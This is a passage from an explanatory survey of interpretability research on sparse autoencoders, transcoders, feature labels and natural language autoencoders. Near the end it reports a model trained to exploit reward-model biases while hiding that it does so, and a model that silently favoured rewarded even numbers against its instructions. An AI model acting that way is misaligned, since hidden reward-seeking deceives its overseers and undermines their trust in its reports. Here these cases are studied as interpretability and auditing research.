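and a similar one for the sine. The hand ends up at 455.6 degrees, which is 95.6 degrees after a full turn. That is the position of 17, the right answer.

One dial isn't enough to identify 17, because 59 is at 98.8 degrees, almost the same angle. The network therefore scores each possible answer c by a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over all five dials. If the weights were equal, 17 would score 5, the maximum, because it matches the hand on every dial, while 59 would score only about 0.1.

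A researcher who knew none of this and examined the direction for cos(wa) with k = 35 would find that the numbers 0, 42, 71, 29, 84, 13 and 100 activate it most. No everyday category groups these numbers together, although the formula defines the feature exactly. The network also depends on this frequency and the other four. When Nanda and colleagues removed all five, performance fell to chance, and when they removed the other 95% of frequencies, performance improved slightly.

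Researchers also need the right mathematics to recognize some features. Earlier work on networks that multiply numbers in this way had found a jumble of every frequency. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) reordered the numbers using powers of 3. Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder of some power of 3 when divided by 113, so it can be represented by that power's exponent. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, and their product, 243, is 3⁵, which leaves the remainder 17. None of the network's 512 neurons varied mainly at one frequency when the numbers were in their usual order, but 496 did when they were ordered by exponent. This evidence comes from the structure of the weights and activations, without the kind of removal test that Nanda and colleagues ran. Still, it is a clear case of a feature that looked like noise only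 because of how researchers had arranged the data.

Individual dials may matter little outside the network that uses them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings produce different circuits for the same task, and that some simple networks use far more frequencies than transformers do. The general method of adding by rotation is therefore a better candidate for a shared concept than the dial for a single frequency, such as k = 35.

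Language models trained on ordinary text also use dials, but more familiar ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models add numbers from 0 to 99. They described the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first term is a straight line and the others are circles that repeat every T numbers, so together they form a kind of helix. Take 37 + 48. On the T = 10 circle, each unit is 36 degrees, so the final digits 7 and 8 are at 252 and 288 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, the same position as 180 degrees, which represents 5. On the T = 100 circle, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 37 and 48 are at 133.2 and 172.8 degrees. These add up to 306 degrees, the position of 85.

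The T = 10 dial tracks a number's last digit, and the T = 2 dial tracks whether the number is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the helix to decimal notation, which also repeats every 10 and 100. They included T = 100 partly because people count in base ten, so their description already assumes some of the human number system.

To test this, they gave the model GPT-J a different sum and replaced its activation for the first number with the helix for a. They then measured how much the model's score for the answer to a + b rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activation and 6.1 for a general-purpose statistical summary of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not work. But the general-purpose summary worked better than the helix on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the activations probably contain further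 structure that nobody has described. The researchers also couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices.

### One quantity, many latents

A sparse autoencoder can split a single quantity into pieces that are hard to recognise. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model by Anthropic, continues text with a fixed line width. People can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens. It has to count the characters since the last line break, work out the width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit.

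The researchers found ten latents that tracked how many characters into a line the text was. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. A reader would find little in common among the words that activated one of them, because any word can occur 45 characters into a line.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed one continuous, twisting curve. Six directions captured 95% of the variation, and the ten latents marked points along the curve. In a passage where the count was 42, the researchers replaced the part of the activation along these six directions with the average for another count, which changed whether the model started a new line. Removing the six directions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. So the ten puzzling latents are parts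 of one feature that can be described plainly as the number of characters since the last line break.

The curve's strange shape is useful. Attention heads, which move information between tokens in a transformer, rotate the curve for the current count until it nearly lines up with a similar curve for the line width. The match is strongest when the line of text is almost full. A straight line could not be rotated in this way, and it would have to be very long to keep 150 counts clearly apart.

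*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (T-Tech, 2026) reports similar curves in several open models. One latent in Llama 3.1 8B was most active about 62 characters into a line. The automatic labels for such latents often sounded plausible but left out their connection with position. Not every model had learned to count well. GPT-2 XL correctly predicted 19.7% of line breaks, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. T-Tech attributes this gap mainly to differences in the training text.

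Labels can also hide the connection between latents on the same curve. Goodfire found a curve in a language model that arranged words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An autoencoder represented the curve with 23 latents, whose automatic labels included words beginning with "Hor", human evolutionary history and the geometry of triangles. "How well a word rhymes with *door*" is much clearer than any of these. But some of the labels have no obvious link to sound, so they may be wrong, or their latents may have little to do with the curve. It is also unclear whether the model uses the curve to choose rhymes, because Goodfire doesn't report moving activations along it, as it did in its experiment with the car.

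Splitting text into tokens can have a similar effect, because some features describe a whole reply. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary work on autoencoders trained on activations averaged over a whole turn in a conversation. In one example, a model said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active ordinary latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest whole-turn latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles. When a language model was used to judge which latents described a turn more completely, it chose the whole-turn latents 77% of the time, but they were worse at distinguishing one turn from others.

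### Latents that are active almost everywhere

Looking for shared content is especially unhelpful when a latent is active on a large share of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes an experiment on where these dense latents come from. The researchers removed the dense latents' directions from the activations of the model Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned far fewer dense latents than the original autoencoder. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the model's activations.

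Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent can't go below zero, so an autoencoder needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. A label based on only one of the pair describes only the positive or negative side of that quantity.

One group of dense latents has little direct effect on which word comes next, and the tokens it promotes are mostly meaningless fragments. Some of these latents instead affect how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, which researchers measure by entropy:

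H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each token. H is 0 if the model is certain of one token and 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely. The activity of one pair closely followed this entropy, and removing the pair lowered it. "How uncertain the prediction is" describes the pair well, but neither the texts that activate it nor the words it promotes would suggest that label. Other latents in the same group barely affected entropy, and their function is unknown.

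Another group of features seems to change meaning from one text to the next. In one passage, the first latent of a pair was active on facts about casinos and the second on the search for a buyer. In another passage, the same two were active on healthcare and a press conference. The researchers steered the model towards one latent or the other and asked a second language model which latent's example passages the result resembled. The second model rated 4% of the results for this pair unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71% when they came from other texts.

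These latents may work like "the former" and "the latter", which pick out different things in each text. Their role would then be easy to describe, although no list of topics could label them. The researchers can't rule out that the latents instead represent some general property that is hard to put into words. Overall, the researchers explained less than half of the dense latents.

### Features known by their effects

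Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on a model's output than by what activates them. The study of dense latents found 21 in a layer near the end of Gemma 2 2B that each raised or lowered the scores of many possible next tokens starting with the same letter. They made up a fifth of the dense latents in that layer. The texts that activate such a latent can be about anything, because the shared letter belongs to words the model has not yet produced.

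Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that was active on texts about business and competition. Amplifying it made the model more likely to write about war. Neither the feature's inputs nor its effect on the output fully describes it, but together they suggest that it promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

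Researchers tested two ways of finding how a feature affects a model's output. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns activations into scores for words, which shows which words the feature promotes. The other amplifies the feature in real texts and records which words' scores change most. To check a description, a judge model had to use it to pick which of three sets of generated texts came from amplifying the feature. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one type of Gemma-2 feature, labels based on the texts that activate it succeeded 49% of the time, and labels based on the words it promotes succeeded 56% of the time. Combining the methods raised the success rate to about 66%.

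The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents. In 41 cases they were similar. In 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, in another 23 the promoted words suggested a broader concept, and in 13 there was no clear connection. A latent can therefore seem to have a good label and still do something the label leaves out.

Output descriptions can also help with "dead" latents, which never activate on the texts researchers have collected, so a labeller has no examples to read. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the words these latents promote to write new prompts. The prompts activated 62% of the dead latents they tested in one part of Gemma-2 and 9% in another. But most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and a single token, so they are weak evidence that the latents matter in normal text.

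The method has its own limitation, because it describes a feature using words from the model's vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect it to work poorly for features that represent position. A feature that counts characters in an early layer affects the output only after later layers have compared the count with the line width, so the words it promotes directly may be uninformative.

### Labels that come too easily

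People can find a pattern in almost any direction if they look only at the texts that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described events and began with dates. In novels, they described people taking out objects such as a document or a business card.

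Across four collections of text, the neurons in the study showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and in 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. The researchers' explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of any direction is likely to contain a cluster of them. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the cluster at the far end differs from one collection to another. The study covered only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, but it gives a good reason to distrust a label based on one kind of text.

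Labels based on many texts are also weak evidence that a model has learned a feature, because Heap and colleagues found high label scores even for random networks. They gave Pythia language models random weights with the same average size and spread as the trained ones. The gap in label scores between the trained and random networks was smallest for the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random input every time it appeared. In the random networks, "horse" always starts from the same list of numbers, so its activations can remain similar enough for an autoencoder to give the word a latent. The label "the word *horse*" is then accurate even though the network has learned nothing about horses.

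Heap and colleagues suggest checking how many different tokens activate a latent. They again used entropy, with p as the share of a latent's activity on each token. In trained models, latents in later layers tended to activate on more tokens, while in random models they still activated on only one or a few. High entropy alone doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, because latents from the control with random inputs also had it.

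Autoencoders also need to be compared with partly random ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of autoencoders at or near random values and trained the rest on real language models. These versions scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of whether latents can be used to edit a model's knowledge, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

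Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. If this also happens in real models, an unlabelled latent may be a mixture of features, and a rare feature may have no latent.

Some measures do pass these checks. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* found that scores based on matching latents to labelled attributes clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones and from random activations. But these scores need human annotations, so they can't confirm a feature that nobody knows how to annotate.

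### How to diagnose an unlabelled latent

Before describing a latent as a foreign concept, researchers should make four checks.

1. **Look at what it does to the output.** List the words the latent promotes, then amplify and remove it in real texts. Record changes in uncertainty, punctuation and line breaks as well as in words. If the latent is in an early layer, trace its effect through the later ones.

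2. **Try other texts.** Collect examples from several kinds of writing, then change one thing at a time. If wrapping the same words at a different width changes the latent's activity, for instance, it may be tracking line length.

3. **Study its neighbours.** Look for latents that point in similar or opposite directions, or that are active on nearby values of some quantity. Average the activations by position, number or date, and see whether they form a line or a curve. For mathematical tasks, try more than one way of ordering the inputs.

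4. **Compare it with random baselines.** Repeat the analysis on random directions, on a copy of the model with random weights and on an autoencoder with random parts. If a pattern is just as strong there, it is not evidence of a learned feature. Removing or amplifying the latent should also change the model's behaviour more than an equal change along a random direction does.

No feature in these studies has clearly passed all four checks for a foreign concept. The dials for addition have no everyday name, but anyone who knows the mathematics can understand them. The best remaining candidates are the dense latents whose topic changes from text to text and the more than half of dense latents that researchers could not explain. One unexplained pair lies close to the direction in which the model's activations vary most. The number activations also contain structure beyond the helix, but that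 structure may not be a single feature.

The retraining experiment makes it unlikely that dense latents in general are artefacts of training the autoencoder, but individual ones may still be mixtures of several ordinary features. The solved cases may also make the remaining latents look easier to explain than they are, because researchers often chose tasks, such as addition and line breaking, where they could already measure the relevant quantity. They have no such guide for most unlabelled latents.

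## How much of a model's computation do nameable features explain?

Explaining individual latents does not show how much of a model they account for. Describing a model in words loses something at each step. A dictionary of latents fails to rebuild part of the activations, some latents get a bad label or none, and an accurate label may still be too vague to predict exactly when its latent is active. Researchers measure these losses in different units, so they can't be multiplied into a single percentage of the model explained. The strictest test is to run the model from the labels alone.

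### What the dictionary leaves out

Let y be an activation, ŷ the dictionary's rebuilt version and ȳ the average activation. The fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²,

where E is the average over tokens. A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that always guesses the average activation scores 1.

Much recent work applies this measure to transcoders. Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a feedforward block, which processes each token separately. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the block's output from the block's input, so it can replace the block. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small 18-layer model. Zhuo, Zhang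 and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained one on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Model | Latents in total | Active per token | Reconstruction error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% | Zhuo and colleagues |

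These averages combine layers with very different errors. When Zhuo and colleagues gave each of Qwen's 36 layers the same number of active latents, the error was 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. Doubling the number of latents lowered the average error by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many latents.

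*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested whether the missing part, called the error, consists of undiscovered features, using autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Suppose an autoencoder has no latent for legal Latin. Whenever the model represents legal Latin, the error contains that feature's direction in proportion to its strength, so a linear formula applied to the original activation can predict that part of the error. The best such formula for each autoencoder predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error.

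The rest of the error, the unpredictable part, stayed about the same size in the middle layers as the autoencoders grew, provided the number of active latents was fixed. The researchers then trained new autoencoders on the two parts of one autoencoder's error. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and labels for its latents scored about five percentage points lower. A better method of choosing which latents to activate barely reduced the unpredictable part. The model's computation still depends on both parts, since leaving out either one raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

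Engels and colleagues conclude that the unpredictable part of the reconstruction error probably contains fewer features that a larger autoencoder could learn than the predictable part does. The unpredictable part might not consist of separate directions. Some of the predictable part may be ordinary features that were too rare to get a latent. Reconstruction error therefore doesn't measure how much of a model consists of nameless features.

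An autoencoder can reconstruct an activation with low error even when people understand only part of that activation. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined how a model predicts which person's name should complete a sentence. The autoencoder explained 99.7% of the variance in the activation at the final position, but the fifteen latents that the paper interpreted explained only 30.7%.

### What the error costs the model

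A small error may fall on information the model needs, and a large one on information it ignores. Researchers therefore put the rebuilt activation back into the model and measure its loss on text, the same −log P that training lowers, averaged over tokens. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual score:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rebuilt) / (L_zero − L_original).

L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the activation. A score of 1 means the rebuilt activation works as well as the original, 0 means it works no better than zeros, and a negative score means it works worse than zeros.

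This score can make the rebuilt activation look better than it is, because setting a whole activation to zero often increases the loss enormously. Suppose the loss is 3.2 for the original model, 10.2 with zeros and 3.9 with the rebuilt activation. The score is 0.9, even though the 0.7 increase in loss means that the model typically gives the correct next token about half the probability it did before.

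The damage is easier to interpret when the model is compared with earlier stages of its own training. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced one feedforward block of Pythia 160M, a small language model, with a transcoder. The loss rose to that of a version of Pythia trained on only 25% of the data. With a sparse autoencoder at the same layer, the loss matched that of a version trained on about 10%. These comparisons are rough, because Pythia's loss on the test texts didn't fall steadily during training.

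Replacing every block is harder, because each replacement's errors change the input to the next. When Ameisen and colleagues did this in their 18-layer model, its most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They had excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts written for its own tasks. The choice of prompts may explain much of the difference.

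### How much of a circuit passes through errors

Researchers also ask how much of the computation behind a single answer they can trace. Ameisen and colleagues draw this computation as a graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the possible outputs, and its connections show how strongly one node affects another. The graph also has an error node at each layer and token, which supplies whatever the transcoder missed. Error nodes have no inputs, so a path traced backwards from the answer stops when it reaches one.

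Two scores measure how often this happens. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged across nodes with more weight on those that matter more to the answer. (It is unrelated to Yeh and colleagues' completeness score for chosen sets of concepts.) The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens through latents alone.

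The replacement score is usually lower than completeness because errors accumulate along a path. If 90% of every node's input comes from latents or tokens, about 59% (0.9⁵) of the influence along a five-step path is free of errors. On 100 prompts, Zhuo and colleagues measured an average completeness of 0.90 and a replacement score of 0.62, so error nodes supplied 38% of the traced influence on the answer. The software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) reached a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on two smaller models.

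A shorter path can raise the replacement score even when the latents are hardly better at each step. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got completeness scores of 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with a separate transcoder for each layer, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Cross-layer latents shorten the path by merging a chain of similar latents into one, which the researchers warn may also hide steps that the original model takes.

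The method fails on some prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request to write malware, even though the request was disguised with odd capitals and misspellings. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request.

A graph can also score high but explain the computation poorly, because these graphs don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as the answer. Both scores also count every latent as explained, even if no one can name it.

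### How good are the labels?

Automated label scoring began with neurons. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues had one language model write a description of a GPT-2 neuron and another use that description to predict the neuron's activity on new text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. This method, called simulation scoring, takes a lot of compute because it requires a prediction for every token. Heap and colleagues describe two methods that take less compute and are now common. In detection, a model reads a label and decides which texts activate the latent. In fuzzing, the model sees texts with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the latent.

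In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used simulation to score publicly available labels for latents in Llama-3.1-8B. The average correlation was 0.43. If a typical latent had that correlation, its label would account for only about a fifth of the variation in its activity. Li and colleagues also trained language models to write labels from a latent's direction alone. The best model's labels averaged about 0.46, slightly better than the labels it was trained on.

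A latent that responds to a nameable concept can still score low if its label is wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent whose public label was about instructions for web development. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate it at all. A language model trained to explain latents produced a new label, code in the programming language Dart, and texts written to fit that one activated the latent strongly. Another latent was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

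Overly broad labels seem to be common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check in which language models converted some labels into exact text-matching rules. About half the labels were almost perfect, and the others were too broad to varying degrees. The paper gives the example of a latent that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the collected texts, the label will probably be just "Tom" and still get a perfect score.

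A label can also be true of a latent without distinguishing it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand, and found that 82% shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 of them. On average, a label narrowed the choice to about seven latents. This overlap is partly because the latents come from two models and many layers, and several layers may well represent plurals. But the experts' notes also describe differences that the labels omit. For example, one latent responds to plurals mainly in algebra.

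Detection scores can't reveal this problem, because they compare each label only with its own latent. McCann suggests giving a judge a label and two texts, one that activates the latent and one that activates only a similar latent. A label that fits both equally well would score about 0.5, the same as guessing. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) ran a similar test on five latents related to coffee. It used words chosen to match each description, such as "Urban roast bar" for the latent about café culture, but the descriptions didn't predict which latent would activate most.

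*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and proposes a standard for judging the labels given to latents. Under this standard, a label has weak support if it only fits selected examples that activate the latent, and moderate support if it predicts the latent's activity on new texts. Stronger support requires testing the label on near misses and showing that it separates the latent from similar ones. Few of the scores usually reported for whole dictionaries meet that standard.

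### Running a layer from its labels

Paulo and Belrose tested whether labels contain enough information to do a latent's job. Their transcoder for the sixth layer of Pythia 160M had 32,768 latents, of which it kept the 32 most active for each token. Its output was

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂,

where x is the block's input and TopK sets all but the 32 largest values to zero. The first part of the formula, W₁x + b₁, decides how active each latent is. The researchers replaced it with a language model, Llama 3 8B, that saw only the text and the latents' labels.

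An automated system first wrote a one-sentence label for each latent. The researchers then gave Llama a text and one label, and had it rate from 0 to 9 how well the text's last token fit the label. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama assigned to each. They repeated this for every latent on 10,000 texts, which took about 327 million predictions.

Llama's ratings were far too high overall, so the researchers rescaled them separately for each latent. Suppose a latent is active on one token in a thousand, but Llama rates 200 in a thousand above zero. Rescaling gives the highest-rated token a realistic level of activity and sets the rest to zero. This corrects how often the latent is active, but the highest-rated token may still be the wrong one. The researchers then kept the 32 highest predictions for each token, passed them through the rest of the transcoder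 and had Pythia predict the next token.

When the researchers predicted every latent's activity from its label, Pythia's loss matched that of a version trained on only 10% to 15% of the data. Setting the transcoder's sparse output to zero gave about the same loss. Predicting that every latent was inactive, without using the labels, would have worked almost as well. Results for the autoencoder were similar. Replacing only some of the latents was also no better than zeroing them, and choosing those latents at random was worse than choosing the ones with the best label scores. Without the rescaling, Pythia performed as though it had barely been trained.

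Paulo and Belrose mainly blame low specificity. Specificity is the share of inactive latents that the predictor correctly leaves off. For a typical token, 32 latents are active and 32,736 are not. At 99% specificity, the predictor would wrongly switch on about 327 latents, ten times the number that should be active. Paulo and Belrose observed a specificity of only about 80%. If that rate applied to all the latents, the predictor would wrongly switch on about 6,500 for every token. Even if it found all 32 active latents, they would make up only 0.5% of those it switched on.

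Specificity would have to be about 99.9% to keep the mistakes down to 32. Rescaling removes many of the false positives, but it also turns off some latents that should be active. A label can therefore correctly describe what a latent responds to and still be useless for running the model, because it must also rule out activation in the tens of thousands of cases where the latent is inactive.

### Bad labels or nameless features?

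The rewriting experiment doesn't show that Pythia computes with features that people can't name, because a nameless feature is only one possible reason for the predictor to fail. It would also fail if an ordinary feature had a careless label, if the label was limited to one sentence, or if Llama misapplied a good label. The labelling method also affects how well labels predict. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) compared labels for the same 512 latents and found that those based on machine-generated examples were less predictive than those based on real texts.

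Part of the failure may come from the rescaling, because its settings came from a large separate sample of text and fitted the test texts imperfectly. When the researchers used the true distribution of activity on the test texts instead, the rewritten model did better than the one with zeros. This suggests that the labels contained some useful information, though it isn't a fair test of them because it uses information a real predictor wouldn't have.

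The experiment is also small and dated. It rewrote one block of a 160-million-parameter model, and newer language models might write better labels and apply them more accurately. Nobody appears to have repeated it on a larger model, which would take a lot of computation. Predicting every latent in Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder for Qwen, for example, would take 1.2 million predictions per token, and keeping false alarms from outnumbering the 360 latents that should be active would require a specificity of about 99.97%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a newer approach that avoids separate labels by translating a whole activation into text and rebuilding the activation from that text.

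A better experiment would keep the latents and the predictor fixed and change only what the predictor is given. Researchers could choose a few hundred latents that already pass the checks against random baselines. For each latent, the predictor would try to forecast its activity on new texts in four conditions:

- with the existing label;
- with a longer description that specialists have revised using near misses;
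- with two hundred sorted example texts and no description;
- with a label belonging to another latent, to show how well it does without relevant information.

The researchers should include some latents with exact known rules, such as "active only on the word *Tuesday*", to measure the predictor's own mistakes. They should also keep the dictionary's reconstruction error out of the result. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a way to do this by replacing the original activation h with h + D(z′ − z), where z is the true activity of the latents, z′ is the predicted activity and D is the matrix of latent directions. This keeps the part of h that the dictionary missed, so any rise in loss comes from the wrong predictions.

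If the revised description works where the existing label failed, the label was bad. If the examples work but repeated attempts at a description don't, the latent is a serious candidate for a nameless feature that can be learned from examples. If neither works, the predictor may be too weak, or the latent may track something that is hard to recognise from the text, such as a step in an unfinished calculation.

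## Can a model's activations be translated into English?

Paulo and Belrose's one-sentence labels were not enough to run even one block of a small model. A newer method doesn't use latents, and instead has a language model describe a whole activation in a few short passages of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that another model could rebuild most of the activation from such a description alone. Later experiments show that this doesn't prove the English captured what the activation contained.

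### From numbers to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer is a complete copy of that model. Researchers give it a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and they insert the activation where the numbers for one word would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets of text. The reconstructor is a copy that includes only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads only the text and outputs an estimate of the activation.

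If h is the activation, z the verbalizer's text and R(z) the reconstructor's estimate, training lowers

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,

where E is the average over activations and the texts written for them. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. This is one minus the fraction of variance unexplained, so a higher score is better.

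Training that began with unmodified copies was unstable. The verbalizer had never processed a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be tracking at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. This warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

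They then trained both models on the reconstruction error, using ordinary regression for the reconstructor and reinforcement learning for the verbalizer. The reinforcement learning made descriptions more likely if the reconstructor could rebuild the activation well from them. A penalty kept the verbalizer's wording close to the style of the warm start. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

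Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require anyone to choose concepts in advance, and the verbalizer can use any phrase in English. But text can give a low reconstruction error without being true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while FVE went up.

### Evidence that the text means something

In one test, the researchers changed a description and checked whether the model's behaviour changed to match. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model went on to use. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the text. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference,

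Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z_original).

Adding a multiple of Δ to the model's own activation at the line break made the couplet end in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other endings were odd, such as a mouse "in a house of a cat".

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so Δ may just have made that word more likely. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they asked the model for an odd number but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no instruction to do so. The effect was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up on the public version of the model.

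*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* proposes a weaker reading of this result. The added difference may work like an extra prompt line about a penalty for even numbers. The experiment would then show that the altered state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. Both experiments test the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. A reconstructor that turns "mouse" into a suitable direction would be enough for success, even if much of the original description were wrong.

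The verbalizer contributed more to an audit of a model with a hidden objective. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that score AI models during training. It had then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because the study listed a bias toward chocolate. An AI auditor had to find the common cause of such habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors given the verbalizer's descriptions but not the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while auditors without the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time.

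This is useful for auditing, but it doesn't show where the information came from. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information about the invented study. It may have decoded the objective from the activation, or the activation may have triggered information already in its weights.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a cleaner test in October 2026. They took the activations for single words and combined them as in the well-known analogy

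king − man + woman ≈ queen.

They gave the combined activation to verbalizers trained only on ordinary ones. Across four open models and about 30,000 combinations, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the right fourth word. The subtracted word almost never appeared. The verbalizers might have produced "queen" from "woman" by loose association, so the researchers also looked only at cases where the third word's activation never produced the answer by itself. The right word still appeared in 77% to 82% of those descriptions.

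So the verbalizers' words systematically follow directions in activation space, at least at the position of the word itself. At later positions in the prompt, the results were weaker for most of the models. Because the test relied on words such as capitals, currencies and past tenses, it can't show what a verbalizer does with a feature that has no word.

### False descriptions with good scores

In an extreme case, every description can be false and the FVE can still be a perfect 1. Suppose there are only four possible activations, from texts about dogs, ships, taxes and music, and the verbalizer describes them as "bread", "snow", "chairs" and "Portugal", in that order. The reconstructor can learn which word goes with which activation and rebuild all four exactly.

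Other researchers used the released code to see how close a real autoencoder could come to this. They trained two versions for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The first had the normal warm start. For the second version's warm start, they used statements Claude had written that were related to the text but false. For example, if the text was an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, the statement might be that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After the warm start, the first version had an FVE of 0.61 and the second 0.33. By the end of training, they had reached 0.70 and 0.68. Claude then checked the claims in each version's descriptions against the original texts, and rated 99.3% of the second version's claims implausible.

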